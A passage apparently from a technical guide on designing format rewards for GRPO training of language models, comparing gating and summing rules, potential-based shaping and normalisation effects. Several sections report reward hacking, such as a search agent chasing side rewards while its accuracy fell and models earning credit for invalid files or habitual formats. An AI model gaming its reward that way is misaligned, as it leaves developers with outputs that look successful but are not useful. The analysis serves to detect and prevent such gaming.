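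The simplest version is half credit. Özeren and Assenmacher (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs*, gave a format reward of 1 for the full structure, 0.5 if a certain part was missing and 0 otherwise. They trained an ordinary model, which reasons in words, and a latent-reasoning model, which feeds its internal state back to itself instead of writing out its steps. On GSM8K, GRPO raised the ordinary model's score from 62.6% to 72.6% but didn't help the latent-reasoning model. Neither model was also trained with an all-or-nothing format reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether half credit made a difference.

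Hu and Wu divided the reward for JSON recipes into more parts. An output could earn 1 for containing all the required field names, 1 for parsing, 0.4 for a Markdown code fence with a JSON label, and up to 0.5 for content that matched the reference, with a tiny penalty for unsuitable length. They then removed one part at a time:

| Reward | Valid JSON | Structural accuracy | Content accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
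| All parts | 92.1% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Without the parsing part | 68.3% | 85.2% | 83.0% |
| Without the required-fields part | 90.5% | 45.6% | 85.0% |
| Without the code-fence part | 88.2% | 87.1% | 84.2% |

A model can evidently learn to write JSON that parses without learning to include the right fields, so the checker needs both tests. In the version without the parsing part, the structural score was higher than the share of outputs that parsed, so it must give credit to some records that don't parse. Since every version added up separate parts, the experiment can't show whether partial credit works better than a single test that requires every part to be right. It also used only about 500 training samples and a fixed schema (a definition of a record's fields and what each may contain).

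Two of the formulas in this design conflict if copied as written. One rewards a code fence, while the other passes the output to a standard JSON parser, which rejects text inside a fence. The program presumably removes the fence before parsing, but the formulas don't include that step. The test for required fields, as written, only looks for their names somewhere in the output, so a record could pass by mentioning "steps" in a sentence.

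For *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 JSON schemas, many long and deeply nested. Even GPT-4o's output failed to parse 8% of the time and broke the schema another 13%. Lu and colleagues argued that an all-or-nothing score would be too sparse, so their validator scored each output by its share of correct tokens. If the text didn't parse, the validator split it at the error and checked the rest.

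They trained Llama-3.2-3B on 10,000 samples with each kind of score. The share of outputs that satisfied the schema tests rose from 28.5% to 31.2% with the all-or-nothing score and to 35.6% with the graded one. This supports partial credit for complicated structures, though there was only one run per setting and the reward also included a learned reward model. On competition maths problems with answers in JSON, the all-or-nothing version scored 39.4% and the graded version 35.6%, about the same as the untrained model, so the graded score improved structure without improving answers. Letting the model write comments about each field as it went helped structure more than either score did, raising the share that satisfied the schema tests to 44.9%.

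*SEVA* (2026) trained a model to check claims against sources. With a binary reward, 72% of outputs were valid, the same as before reinforcement learning. A graded reward raised this to 100% and also improved the F1 score, but it covered more than format. A binary test of format alone should have given the model something to learn from, because about 93% of groups of eight outputs would have had mixed scores if validity was similar across prompts. The problem was probably what the binary reward measured.

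*Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025) compares rewards for training a 7-billion-parameter model to call software tools. A binary reward, given only when the reasoning format and the tool call were both right, worked best. The alternatives gave 0.2 for the right reasoning format, or that plus another 0.2 for the right function name, even when the call was wrong. The paper attributes their weaker results to the model learning superficial features, which is plausible, but it doesn't measure this. This comparison tests whether to reward format when the call is wrong, not whether to check format at all. The format check was also useful, since removing it from the binary reward lowered accuracy on one subset from 80.4% to 76.2%.

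An all-or-nothing score is therefore a sensible default for a few tags. Partial credit makes sense when the structure has many parts and few outputs get all of them right, but the scored parts should not overlap. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) gives 0.5 for including all the tags and another 0.5 for following the expected structure, so an output missing one tag can lose both. It also gives 0.5 for a numeric answer and 0.1 each for non-empty reasoning and a non-empty answer. A wrong answer in perfect format can therefore earn 1.7, compared with the 2 given for correctness.

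The parts should also cover everything the developer needs. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) adds 0.5 for each of six tags that appears exactly once, subtracts 0.5 for each that doesn't, and gives further points for their order and for starting and ending correctly. The score doesn't require any text between the tags.

### Several answer formats in one run

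A developer who trains on several datasets may need several format checks. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mixture of maths, code, translation and conversation. Under the instructions, GSM8K answers had to follow four hash marks, while MATH answers had to be boxed. In three comparison runs, they trained Qwen3-8B with scores from learned reward models, and it ended up boxing every answer in all three. Its GSM8K score fell from 32.0% to zero each time because the evaluation program searched for hash marks.

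The models had not forgotten grade-school arithmetic, since their scores on MATH, where a boxed answer was the correct format, rose from 19.8% to between 35.8% and 72.6%. Feng and colleagues call the models' behaviour format hacking, but the models may just have formed a habit that the reward models didn't discourage. With task-specific rewards, including a rule that compared numerical answers on maths problems, the same starting model reached 95.3% on GSM8K.

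The simplest approach is to ask for the same marker in every dataset. If the formats have to differ, each prompt needs a label that tells the checker which rules to apply. *Saliency-R1* (2025) does this for three tasks that involve picking out objects in images. Half of the format reward depends on the think and answer blocks, which are the same for all three tasks. The other half depends on the task's own syntax, so an output that uses another task's tags loses that half even if the tags are well formed.

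## Combining the two checks into one score

The checker for the pen problem checks accuracy only if the format is valid, so an output with the right answer but an empty think block gets no reward. There are other ways to combine the two checks, and the best choice depends mainly on how often the model is right and whether an invalid output is still useful.

If the checks run separately, every rollout falls into one of four cases: correct and valid, correct but invalid, wrong but valid, or wrong and invalid. The developer has to give each case a score.

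A correct answer in an invalid output can earn credit only if the program can still extract it. For example, the answer may be in a box even though the output fails the format check because it lacks reasoning tags. If the extractor needs the missing tags, the program can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one, and only three cases remain: valid and correct, valid and incorrect, and invalid.

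### Five rules

The simplest rule is a weighted sum, which adds a format bonus w to the accuracy reward if the format is valid. A validity gate gives the accuracy reward only if the format is valid, while a correctness gate gives the format bonus only if the answer is correct. A fixed penalty subtracts w from the score of an invalid output, and a discount instead multiplies the score by 1 − w.

| Rule | w | Correct, valid | Correct, invalid | Wrong, valid | Wrong, invalid | Cases ranked equal |
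|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | None |
| Weighted sum | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Correct but invalid, wrong but valid |
| Validity gate | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All except correct and valid |
| Correctness gate | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Both wrong cases |
| Correctness gate | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Both wrong cases |
| Fixed penalty | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | None |
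| Fixed penalty | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Correct but invalid, wrong but valid |
| Discount | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | Both wrong cases |
| Discount | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All except correct and valid |

Some of these rules are equivalent under GRPO. GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, so adding the same number to all four scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the advantages. The penalty's scores are the sum's scores minus w, so the two rules train the model identically. Dividing the correctness gate's scores by 1 + w turns it into a discount. A bonus of 0.1 is equivalent to a discount of about 9%, and a bonus of 1 to a discount of 50%. A discount of 100% is the same as the validity gate.

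If we rescale the scores so that a correct, valid output gets 1 and a wrong, invalid one gets 0, the developer only has to choose the scores for a right answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format. Adding the two checks gives some credit for both. The correctness gate gives credit only for the right answer in the wrong format, and the validity gate gives credit for neither.

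The strict rule in *SimpleRL-Zoo* gave any output in an invalid format a score of −1, so a correct answer in the wrong format scored lower than an incorrect answer in the right format.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, used the weighted sum with w = 0.1, which gives the four scores in the table's first row. At this weight, every correct output scores higher than every wrong one. At w = 1, a wrong answer in the right format ties with a right answer in the wrong format, and above 1 the wrong answer scores higher.

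Even a small weight can make training suppress a correct answer. *GDEPO* (2026) shows mathematically that a correct rollout can get a negative advantage when other rewards are added to the accuracy reward. Suppose all four rollouts in a group are correct, but one has an invalid format. With w at 0.1, the scores are 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 and 1, and the invalid rollout gets an advantage of −1.73. Every other rule in the table gives it the same advantage, because format is the only difference within the group. The negative advantage teaches the model the format, but it also makes the sound reasoning in that rollout less likely.

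### When validity rises and accuracy stays flat

The best-known failure of the weighted sum occurs when the problems are too hard for the model. If all four rollouts are wrong and two are valid, their scores are w, w, 0 and 0, so the valid ones get an advantage of 1 and the invalid ones −1, whatever the size of w. Training makes valid outputs more common until every rollout scores w. The advantages are then zero, so learning stops without any improvement in accuracy, even though every output is valid.

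Verma attributes this to the model learning to get whichever reward it can already get. The total reward can be misleading because it rises just as it would if the model were learning to solve the problems. With w at 1, a model that formats every answer correctly but gets every one wrong receives half the maximum reward. Plotting the format and correctness rewards separately makes the failure obvious.

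With a single yes-or-no format check, this failure does little lasting harm. Once every output is valid, the format reward has no effect, so training reinforces any later correct answer as strongly as it would without a format reward. Accuracy stays flat because the model almost never finds a correct answer, however the checks are combined. With either gate, validity would probably stay flat too.

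The correctness gate that Verma recommends for this problem is therefore little help. A later chapter of the same book warns that gating remedies reward hacking but doesn't help a model that can't yet earn the accuracy reward. Ding and colleagues avoided this by choosing 1,000 training problems that their starting model solved 25% to 50% of the time.

### A search agent that lost accuracy as its reward rose

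A sum can do more harm when it includes side rewards that the model can keep increasing. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, using a reward that added five parts with fixed weights. The main part was an F1 score from 0 to 1, which measured how closely the answer matched the reference. The model also earned credit for grounding, which meant using words from the retrieved passages, and lost credit for making many tool calls, repeating queries and writing malformed calls.

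At step 500, the agent answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, its training score had risen to about 0.50 and its grounding score was about 88%, but its accuracy had fallen to about 19.9%. The run broke down at step 1,302, when outputs grew too long and were cut off. Training broke down again at step 1,416, even with the length limit doubled.

According to Verma, the agent learned to collect the side rewards because they were easier to earn than the reward for correct answers. That explanation fits the figures, but the description of the agent as searching a lot does not. By step 1,000, it was making only about one query per question, which looks more like a response to the penalty on tool calls.

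The replacement reward multiplied the side rewards by a number that depended on F1:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (side rewards)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises smoothly with x. The multiplier is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.17 when F1 is 0.3, 0.31 when it is 0.5 and 0.73 when it is 1.

Suppose one answer is completely wrong but earns 0.3 in side rewards, while another has an F1 of 0.2 and earns none. Adding the rewards gives scores of 0.3 and 0.2, so the wrong answer ranks higher. With the gate, the scores are 0 and 0.2.

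The advantage of this smooth gate over one that switches from 0 to 1 is partial credit, which gives a nearly right answer more reward than a badly wrong one. If the accuracy check gives only 0 or 1, the smooth gate has only two values, 0 and 0.73, and becomes an ordinary correctness gate with a slightly smaller bonus. Verma prefers the smooth gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that reason is weak, since GRPO treats the reward as a fixed number and never differentiates it.

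The gate also removes the penalties when the answer is wrong, so a wrong answer with malformed tool calls scores 0, the same as one with valid calls. The agent can learn to avoid malformed calls from questions it gets at least partly right, but not from groups in which every answer is completely wrong.

According to Verma, the gate stopped the hacking, but the evidence is mixed. In a later test, an agent trained without the gate did worse than the gated one but didn't collapse, so summing the rewards can't fully explain the earlier breakdown. An agent rewarded on F1 alone did collapse and made many pointless tool calls, which suggests that removing the side rewards would not have solved the problem.

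The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain. The best gated agent averaged 30.8% accuracy in one evaluation and 23.1% in another, each with 500 questions per dataset. It ranked best both times, but the gap between its two scores is larger than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9%, and Verma does not explain it.

None of the reported tests removed only the penalty for malformed calls. The experiment is therefore better evidence about combining several side rewards than about a simple format check, which adds nothing more once every output passes.

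### Paying for the task only if the file is valid

A validity gate prevents a different kind of reward hacking, in which the model earns credit without producing anything usable. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* used such a gate, giving zero to plain text in a file with a .docx name.

In the run without the gate, training reward collapsed after step 40 and the entropy of the model's outputs, a measure of their randomness, rose sharply. Entropy remained stable in the run with the gate. The published comparison covers one small model on one set of office tasks. But even if training had remained stable without the gate, it would be a mistake to give credit for a Word document that won't open, because it is worthless to the user.

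A strict gate was workable in this experiment for two reasons. First, the model already produced many valid files before training. It averaged about 40 out of 100 on held-out office tasks, and since invalid files scored zero and no file could score more than 100, at least about 40% of its submissions were valid. Second, the training algorithm, REINFORCE++, compares rewards across different tasks, while GRPO compares only rollouts for the same prompt. A zero for an invalid file could therefore penalize the model even if it had attempted that task only once.

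The success of the binary reward in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* also supports a validity gate, again for a task where invalid output has little practical value.

### What a gate costs

Under GRPO, a gate leaves more groups with identical scores, and the model learns nothing from those groups. The table shows how many groups of eight contain differing scores if 30% of outputs are valid and 5% are correct, and how many do after the model has learned the format. It assumes that validity and correctness are independent and that the program can read an answer whether or not its format is valid.

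| Rule | 30% of outputs valid | 100% of outputs valid |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum or fixed penalty | 96% | 34% |
| Correctness gate, or discount below 100% | 34% | 34% |
| Validity gate | 11% | 34% |

The sum provides a signal in far more groups at first, but in about 63% of all groups the signal reflects only format, because none of the eight answers is correct. Learning the format is still worthwhile if the developer plans to use a validity gate later, since it triples the share of groups that provide a signal under that gate. Once every output is valid, all the rules give the same advantages, so switching between them has no immediate effect.

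The correctness gate is also a slow way to teach format. If only one output in a group is correct, GRPO gives it the same advantage whether its score is 1 or 1.1, so the format bonus makes no difference. The bonus matters only when a group contains at least two correct outputs and only some of them have valid format. In this example, fewer than 6% of groups contain at least two correct outputs.

When a model's answers are nearly always wrong, Verma suggests trying a warm start, partial credit for answers, or easier problems before adding a gate.

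A gate can also depend on the whole group. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, trained one comparison model with a penalty for reasoning longer than the shortest correct answer in the group. If the group had no correct answer, they set the penalty to zero so that training wouldn't reinforce short wrong answers.

Rewarding short length only when the answer is correct makes sense, because a wrong answer is no more useful for being short. A format reward can help even when the answer is wrong, since a model that learns to write wrong answers in a valid format may later write correct ones that the grading program can read. Early in training, the format reward can be most useful in groups with no correct answers, where making it depend on correctness would remove it.

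### Simple format rewards and restrictive ones

In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for rewarding valid format whether or not the answer is correct. They trained small models on competition maths with many prompt templates, some asking for reasoning tags and others for a separate section that checked the work. Each template had its own format reward. Accuracy and format each counted for up to 1 point, so w was 1.

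When the researchers removed the format rewards from the run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training collapsed after about 1,500 steps and accuracy was consistently lower. The model had largely ignored the templates and written in its usual style. With the format rewards, the model kept improving past 2,000 steps.

This benefit came from keeping the outputs varied, so it may not carry over to a run with a single format. The model could already solve many of the problems before training, scoring 61.8% on a 500-problem test from MATH. Many of its answers would therefore have passed a correctness gate, but the researchers didn't test one.

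Lu and colleagues also report that simple additive format rewards often worked best. They appear to use "additive" to mean adding up credit for each required tag, rather than using complicated conditions or text-matching patterns. Their advice is therefore about how to write the format check, and doesn't show that sums work better than gates.

One restrictive rule, meant to stop the model from continuing with gibberish, led to early collapse. It gave the format reward only if the model stopped within 70 characters of its final boxed answer, so it also denied the reward to responses that added a sensible sentence or two after the box. With w at 1, a correct answer followed by a short explanation would score 1, the same as a wrong answer that stopped promptly.

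That tie may help explain the collapse, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. It would also explain why a large format weight worked with simple tags but did badly under the strict rule in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. If the model learns the format quickly, correct but invalid outputs soon disappear and their score no longer matters. But such outputs remain common if the rule is hard to follow or conflicts with how the model naturally writes, and training keeps treating them as failures.

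### Which rule to use

Before choosing how to combine the checks, the developer should count how many of the starting model's outputs fall into each of the four cases, and keep logging those counts during training. The total reward can't replace the counts because different cases can get the same score. With w at 1, for example, a correct but invalid output and a wrong but valid one both score 1.

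If no one can use an invalid output, a validity gate is the best long-term choice, provided that enough groups already contain an output that is both correct and valid. If the model often gets the answer right but misses the format, it can first learn the format from a weighted sum with a small format weight w. Right answers still score higher than wrong ones if w is well below 1. If the model almost never gets the answer right, there is no need to choose between the two rules yet.

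A correctness gate is most useful for side rewards that the model can keep increasing, such as grounding. *ETR* (2026) applies this gate to a reward based on how the model's uncertainty changes as it reasons. A wrong answer scores −1 regardless of uncertainty, and a correct one scores 1 plus the scaled side reward.

*G3PO* (2026) tests a related idea with a process reward model, a learned model that grades reasoning steps. Under GRPO, adding the model's score to the accuracy reward brought little or no gain. A method that put correctness first and the step scores second improved results on every benchmark. This result matters more for graded side rewards than for tags, because a yes-or-no format reward with w below 1 already ranks every correct output above every wrong one.

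The alternative to a gate is a smaller weight, and NVIDIA has compared the two. Discounting the reward for an invalid output is also a reasonable compromise when that output still has some value, and work on textual belief states uses this approach. For a simple format that the model learns within the first few dozen steps, the choice between these rules will probably matter less than whether the format check accepts every valid output.

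## When a format reward changes which behaviour is best

Under a weighted sum, the behaviour with the highest average reward isn't always the most accurate one. Suppose a model gets 60% of problems right when it reasons freely and 52% right when it reasons in a required structure, and the program can read its answers either way. With a format weight w of 0.1, free reasoning that never passes the format check earns 0.60 on average, while structured reasoning that always passes earns 0.52 + 0.1 = 0.62. Maximising reward would therefore lower accuracy by eight percentage points. This can happen even though every correct output still scores higher than every wrong one, because the guaranteed format bonus of 0.1 is larger than the 0.08 of average reward lost through lower accuracy.

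Structured reasoning is the right choice if the developer really values a valid output at a tenth of a correct answer. But if the developer added the format reward only to speed up learning, the reward unintentionally changes the training goal.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping means adding reward beyond the true objective to make learning faster. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which additions never change the best policy, and traces some well-known failures to other additions. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper quote a failure from Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

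In Klassen's simplified version, each step earns −1, a step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal earns 100. One step forward and one step back then earn −1 + 3 − 1 = 1, so an agent that repeats this forever collects more than it would by reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 when the agent steps back fixes this, because the loop then earns −2, as it did without the bonus.

Potential-based shaping generalises this remedy. The developer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. Moving from state s to state s′ earns an extra

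γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. With no discounting (γ = 1), a rise in potential earns reward and an equal fall costs the same amount.

The best policy stays the same because the extra rewards from any state s onwards add up to −Φ(s), whatever the agent does next. All courses of action from s lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Since the loss is the same for every policy, a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

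Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, only additions of this form are safe in every task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates this result. Another kind of bonus may be harmless in a particular task, but the developer needs a reason specific to that task to believe it is.

### What happens at the end of an output

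For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and an action is the next token. Without discounting, the added rewards over an output of T tokens are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the initial and final ones appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The initial state s₀ is the prompt, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every output in a group, but the final potential Φ(s_T) can differ between outputs.

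*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that a nonzero potential at the end of an episode can break the guarantee that shaping preserves the best behaviour, and that setting the final potential to zero restores it. In one example, an episode can end in a state that gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, or in a state that gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, their totals are 110 and 1,000, so shaping favours the ending with no reward.

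An ordinary format reward has the same flaw. Adding a reward of w for a valid finished output is equivalent to giving that output a potential of w and every other state a potential of zero. The final potential isn't zero, so the theorem doesn't apply. Giving the bonus earlier, for example at the closing answer tag, doesn't help unless the model loses it again before the output ends. Outputs that hit the length limit also need a final potential of zero, because the episode ends there.

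A format reward on the finished output avoids the bicycle problem because the model can collect it only once, whereas an agent that earns a bonus for every well-formed search query has a reason to keep searching. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time bonus can change which course of action scores best.

### How much accuracy the bonus can cost

There is a limit to the damage. For any policy, let A be its expected accuracy and F its validity rate, both between 0 and 1. Its average reward under a weighted sum is A + wF. Let A* and F* be the values for the most accurate policy available, and A′ and F′ the values for the policy with the highest average reward. By definition,

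A′ + wF′ ≥ A* + wF*

and rearranging gives

A* − A′ ≤ w(F′ − F*) ≤ w

The accuracy lost is therefore at most w times the validity gained. Since validity can't rise by more than 1, the loss can't exceed w.

| Validity of the most accurate policy | Largest loss at w = 0.1 | Largest loss at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 points | 100 points |
| 70% | 3 points | 30 points |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

When the format reward has weight w = 1, as DeepSeek's did, the general limit does not guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same. A policy that always gives wrong answers in a valid format earns 1, the same as one that always gives correct answers in an invalid format. *HarnessMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) proves that a bonus can make the wrong action best. In its example, which has the same threshold, an agent can submit its work and earn 1, or check it, which ruins the result and earns 0. Any bonus above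 1 for checking makes checking the best action.

If the most accurate behaviour can also be fully valid, it remains the best behaviour whatever the weight of the format reward. Requiring a box around the answer probably meets this condition for most models. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, trained small models on maths problems with a checker that accepted the last number in the text if the model hadn't boxed an answer. The models gradually stopped boxing their answers. A strict checker prevented this without lowering accuracy.

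The condition can fail even when the extractor rejects every invalid output. Suppose long reasoning gives the right answer on 70% of problems but hits the length limit on 20%, while shorter reasoning always finishes and is right on 69%. With w at 0.1, long reasoning earns 0.70 + 0.08 = 0.78 and shorter reasoning earns 0.69 + 0.10 = 0.79. The format reward therefore makes shorter reasoning the best behaviour, although it is one percentage point less accurate, which is within the bound of two points.

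The derivation assumes that training maximises only A + wF. If training also includes a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model, the same argument limits how far accuracy minus the penalty can fall, so accuracy alone could fall further.

### Why a real run can do much worse

The bound applies to the best policy, which training may never reach. Each update starts from the current policy and depends on the outputs that policy samples, so common outputs have much more influence than rare ones.

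On some problem, a model's outputs might be invalid and wrong 69.9% of the time, valid and wrong 30%, and valid and right 0.1%. With w at 0.1, these outcomes score 0, 0.1 and 1.1, and the mean score is about 0.031. If we treat each outcome as a single action in a basic policy-gradient method, the average push towards it is its probability multiplied by its score's distance above the mean.

| Outcome | Probability | Score | Average push |
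|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid and wrong | 69.9% | 0 | −0.0217 |
| Valid and wrong | 30% | 0.1 | 0.0207 |
| Valid and right | 0.1% | 1.1 | 0.0011 |

The right answer scores eleven times as much as the valid wrong one but gets about a nineteenth of the push.

With exact averages and unlimited steps, training in this example would eventually favour the right answer. A real run has limited samples and steps, so it can settle on outputs that are valid but wrong. The model then gets a reward of w instead of nearly 1 + w, and its accuracy is almost 100 percentage points below the best achievable, however small w is.

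The format reward may not cause such a result, but it does harm if the easiest way to produce valid output is to reason less. Long attempts then become rarer before any of them has succeeded and been reinforced.

Singh and colleagues provide the closest evidence that training on a sensible reward can give poor results, although they rewarded reasoning steps rather than format. They cut each solution into six segments and sampled several continuations from each cut. Each segment earned credit for how much it changed the share of continuations that reached the right answer. With a small weight on this credit, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct ended within three points of its accuracy under ordinary GRPO, but with a large weight, it ended 12.4 points lower.

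In the runs with the large weight, Singh and colleagues compared the step reward's contribution to the update with an independent estimate of the direction that would improve accuracy. The two directions stayed almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.969, even as accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. The model's outputs also became much more random and moved far from the starting model's. Singh and colleagues think that training over-optimised the step reward.

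### A format potential that the theorem allows

A developer can reward progress towards valid format without changing the best policy. A program can detect, as the model writes, when no continuation could make the output valid, much as constrained decoding does. The developer can give a partial output a potential of 0.2 while it can still become valid and 0 once it can't. Every finished or truncated output gets a potential of 0.

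One output for the pen problem goes straight from the think block to the answer block. Another has "So" between the two blocks, which the format check rejects as stray text.

| Point in the output | Valid output: potential | Added reward | Output with stray text: potential | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.2 | – | 0.2 | – |
| End of the think block | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Next token | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
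| Last token before the end | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| End | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | −0.2 | | −0.2 |

Both outputs lose 0.2 in total, so the potential can't change which one is best. But the output with the stray word loses the 0.2 as soon as that word appears, which shows where the format broke. An algorithm that learns how much reward to expect from each partial output can use that information long before the accuracy reward arrives.

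Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several simpler algorithms, adding a potential has the same effect on learning as starting with different estimates of future reward. In this example, the potential would give the learner a head start by making its initial estimate 0.2 higher for an output that can still become valid than for one that can't. Experience would then correct the estimate. The proof doesn't cover large language models, but the same intuition probably applies.

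Standard GRPO can't use this head start because it gives each rollout a single total reward. Here the potential lowers every total by 0.2, so subtracting the group mean removes it. To use the head start, the developer would need Proximal Policy Optimization, which predicts reward from each point in the text, or a version of GRPO that credits parts of an output separately.

This potential also can't create a lasting preference for a format that isn't needed to earn the accuracy reward. A developer who wants such a format anyway has to use a reward that can change the best policy, which may reduce accuracy.

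When a structure does improve results, a model can sometimes learn it from the outcome reward alone. Yi and Song trained a controller that decides when a language model should search, draft, check or submit, and rewarded only the quality of the final result. Across six kinds of task, the number of test episodes that included a check before submission rose from 1 to 113 out of 1,080, though checking was still uncommon.

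### Potentials in language-model training

Recent work on language models has mostly used potentials to measure progress towards the right answer, and some of it deliberately gives up the guarantee that shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Outside language models, *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) had already kept non-zero final potentials to speed up learning.

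In *SHAPE*, Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026) wanted shorter reasoning as well as right answers. They interrupted each solution at several points, had the model answer immediately, and used the share of right answers as the potential. They also lowered the discount factor from 1 towards 0.9 as a segment of reasoning got longer. At a discount of 0.9, a segment that makes no progress loses 0.08 if the potential is 0.8 but only 0.01 if it is 0.1 (before weighting), so padding is penalised most when the model has nearly solved the problem.

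Across three models, this raised average accuracy on five maths benchmarks by 2.6 to 3.8 points over GRPO and shortened outputs by 23% to 32%. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the variable discount can change the best policy, but prove that correct solutions still score higher than wrong ones. The best policy could still give up some accuracy for shorter outputs, just as it could give up some for valid format when the format weight is small.

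Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, claim that their shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Their reward gives wrong answers 0 and correct answers between 0.8 and 1, depending on a learned model's grade of the reasoning. But the sum of their shaping rewards includes the grade of the finished output, a non-zero final potential, so the best policy can change. A policy that is right 80% of the time with the best possible grades would average 0.80, while one that is right 95% of the time with the worst possible grades would average 0.76. The reward still improved average scores by up to 3.9 points over a reward for accuracy alone.

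Measuring progress towards the right answer can also take a lot of computation. Singh and colleagues sampled four continuations per cut, which made up 91% of all generated tokens. Their step reward was 1.5 points ahead of ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates, but 14.3 points behind after the same number of tokens. A format potential would avoid this problem, because a parser needs almost no computation to track whether an output can still become valid. None of these experiments tested one, and it would add little once the model had learned the format.

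## What the training algorithm does to the weights

The previous section's limit of w on the loss in accuracy assumes that training optimizes a fixed objective that includes w. GRPO doesn't optimize exactly that objective, because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. How much a group changes the weights therefore depends on how its rewards differ as well as on w, and in some groups w has no effect.

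### Groups in which the weight cancels

Suppose all four rollouts for the pen problem are wrong, and three of them are valid. Under a weighted sum they score w, w, w and 0. The mean is 0.75w and the standard deviation is 0.433w, so the advantages are

0.25w / 0.433w = 0.577 for each valid rollout

−0.75w / 0.433w = −1.732 for the invalid one

The result is the same for any w above zero. A developer who cuts the format weight from 1 to 0.01 changes nothing in this group. (Many implementations add a tiny constant such as 0.0001 to the denominator, so the cancellation breaks down only when w is about that small.)

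The weight does matter in a group with one rollout of each of the four cases:

| Rollout | Advantage at w = 0.1 | Advantage at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, valid | 1.09 | 1.41 |
| Correct, invalid | 0.90 | 0 |
| Wrong, valid | −0.90 | 0 |
| Wrong, invalid | −1.09 | −1.41 |

These figures use the population standard deviation. The sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1, would make every advantage here about 13% smaller.

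*Mental-R1*, which gives extra weight to correct answers on rare labels, states that the relative weight of the format and answer rewards matters only when both rewards vary within the group; otherwise it cancels. The extra weight on rare labels therefore stops having an effect once nearly every output is valid. The weight can cancel even when both rewards vary. If every valid rollout in a group is right and every invalid one is wrong, the scores are 1 + w and 0, and w cancels.

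Such groups can make up most of the early training. In an earlier example, 63% of groups differed only in format. Lowering w would not change the update from any of them.

This mostly helps when the reward is a simple format check. In groups where every answer is wrong, the model learns the format as strongly with a small format weight as with a large one. In groups with both correct and wrong answers, a small weight keeps the correct ones well ahead. The format reward also stops affecting training once every output is valid, whereas a small reward that keeps varying is riskier because its effect continues.

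### A small reward that took over training

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. An agent received a reward of 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing. At each step it also predicted what it would observe next, and it gained a small reward when its prediction score rose and lost the same amount when the score fell. With a weight of 0.1, these rewards added up to at most 0.1 over an episode, a hundredth of the reward for success.

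Most early attempts failed, so in many groups the main differences came from the small rewards, and GRPO scaled those differences up to full size. Wang tried weighting the small rewards at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were between about 7 and 9 in all three runs, with no trend across the weights, and every run ended with a success rate of 0% or 1%. Advantages could be this large because the software normalised over every step of the four attempts, which meant up to 200 values. In the collapsed runs, the agents completed almost no tasks, even though their predictions became almost perfect.

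Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to the level of ordinary training. Skipping the groups in which every attempt failed helped less, leaving success about 10 points below that level.

Wang's runs provide some evidence that a format reward is less likely to cause collapse. All of them included a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, which is close to a format penalty. The baseline agents had this penalty but no prediction reward, and they never collapsed.

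### Normalising each reward separately

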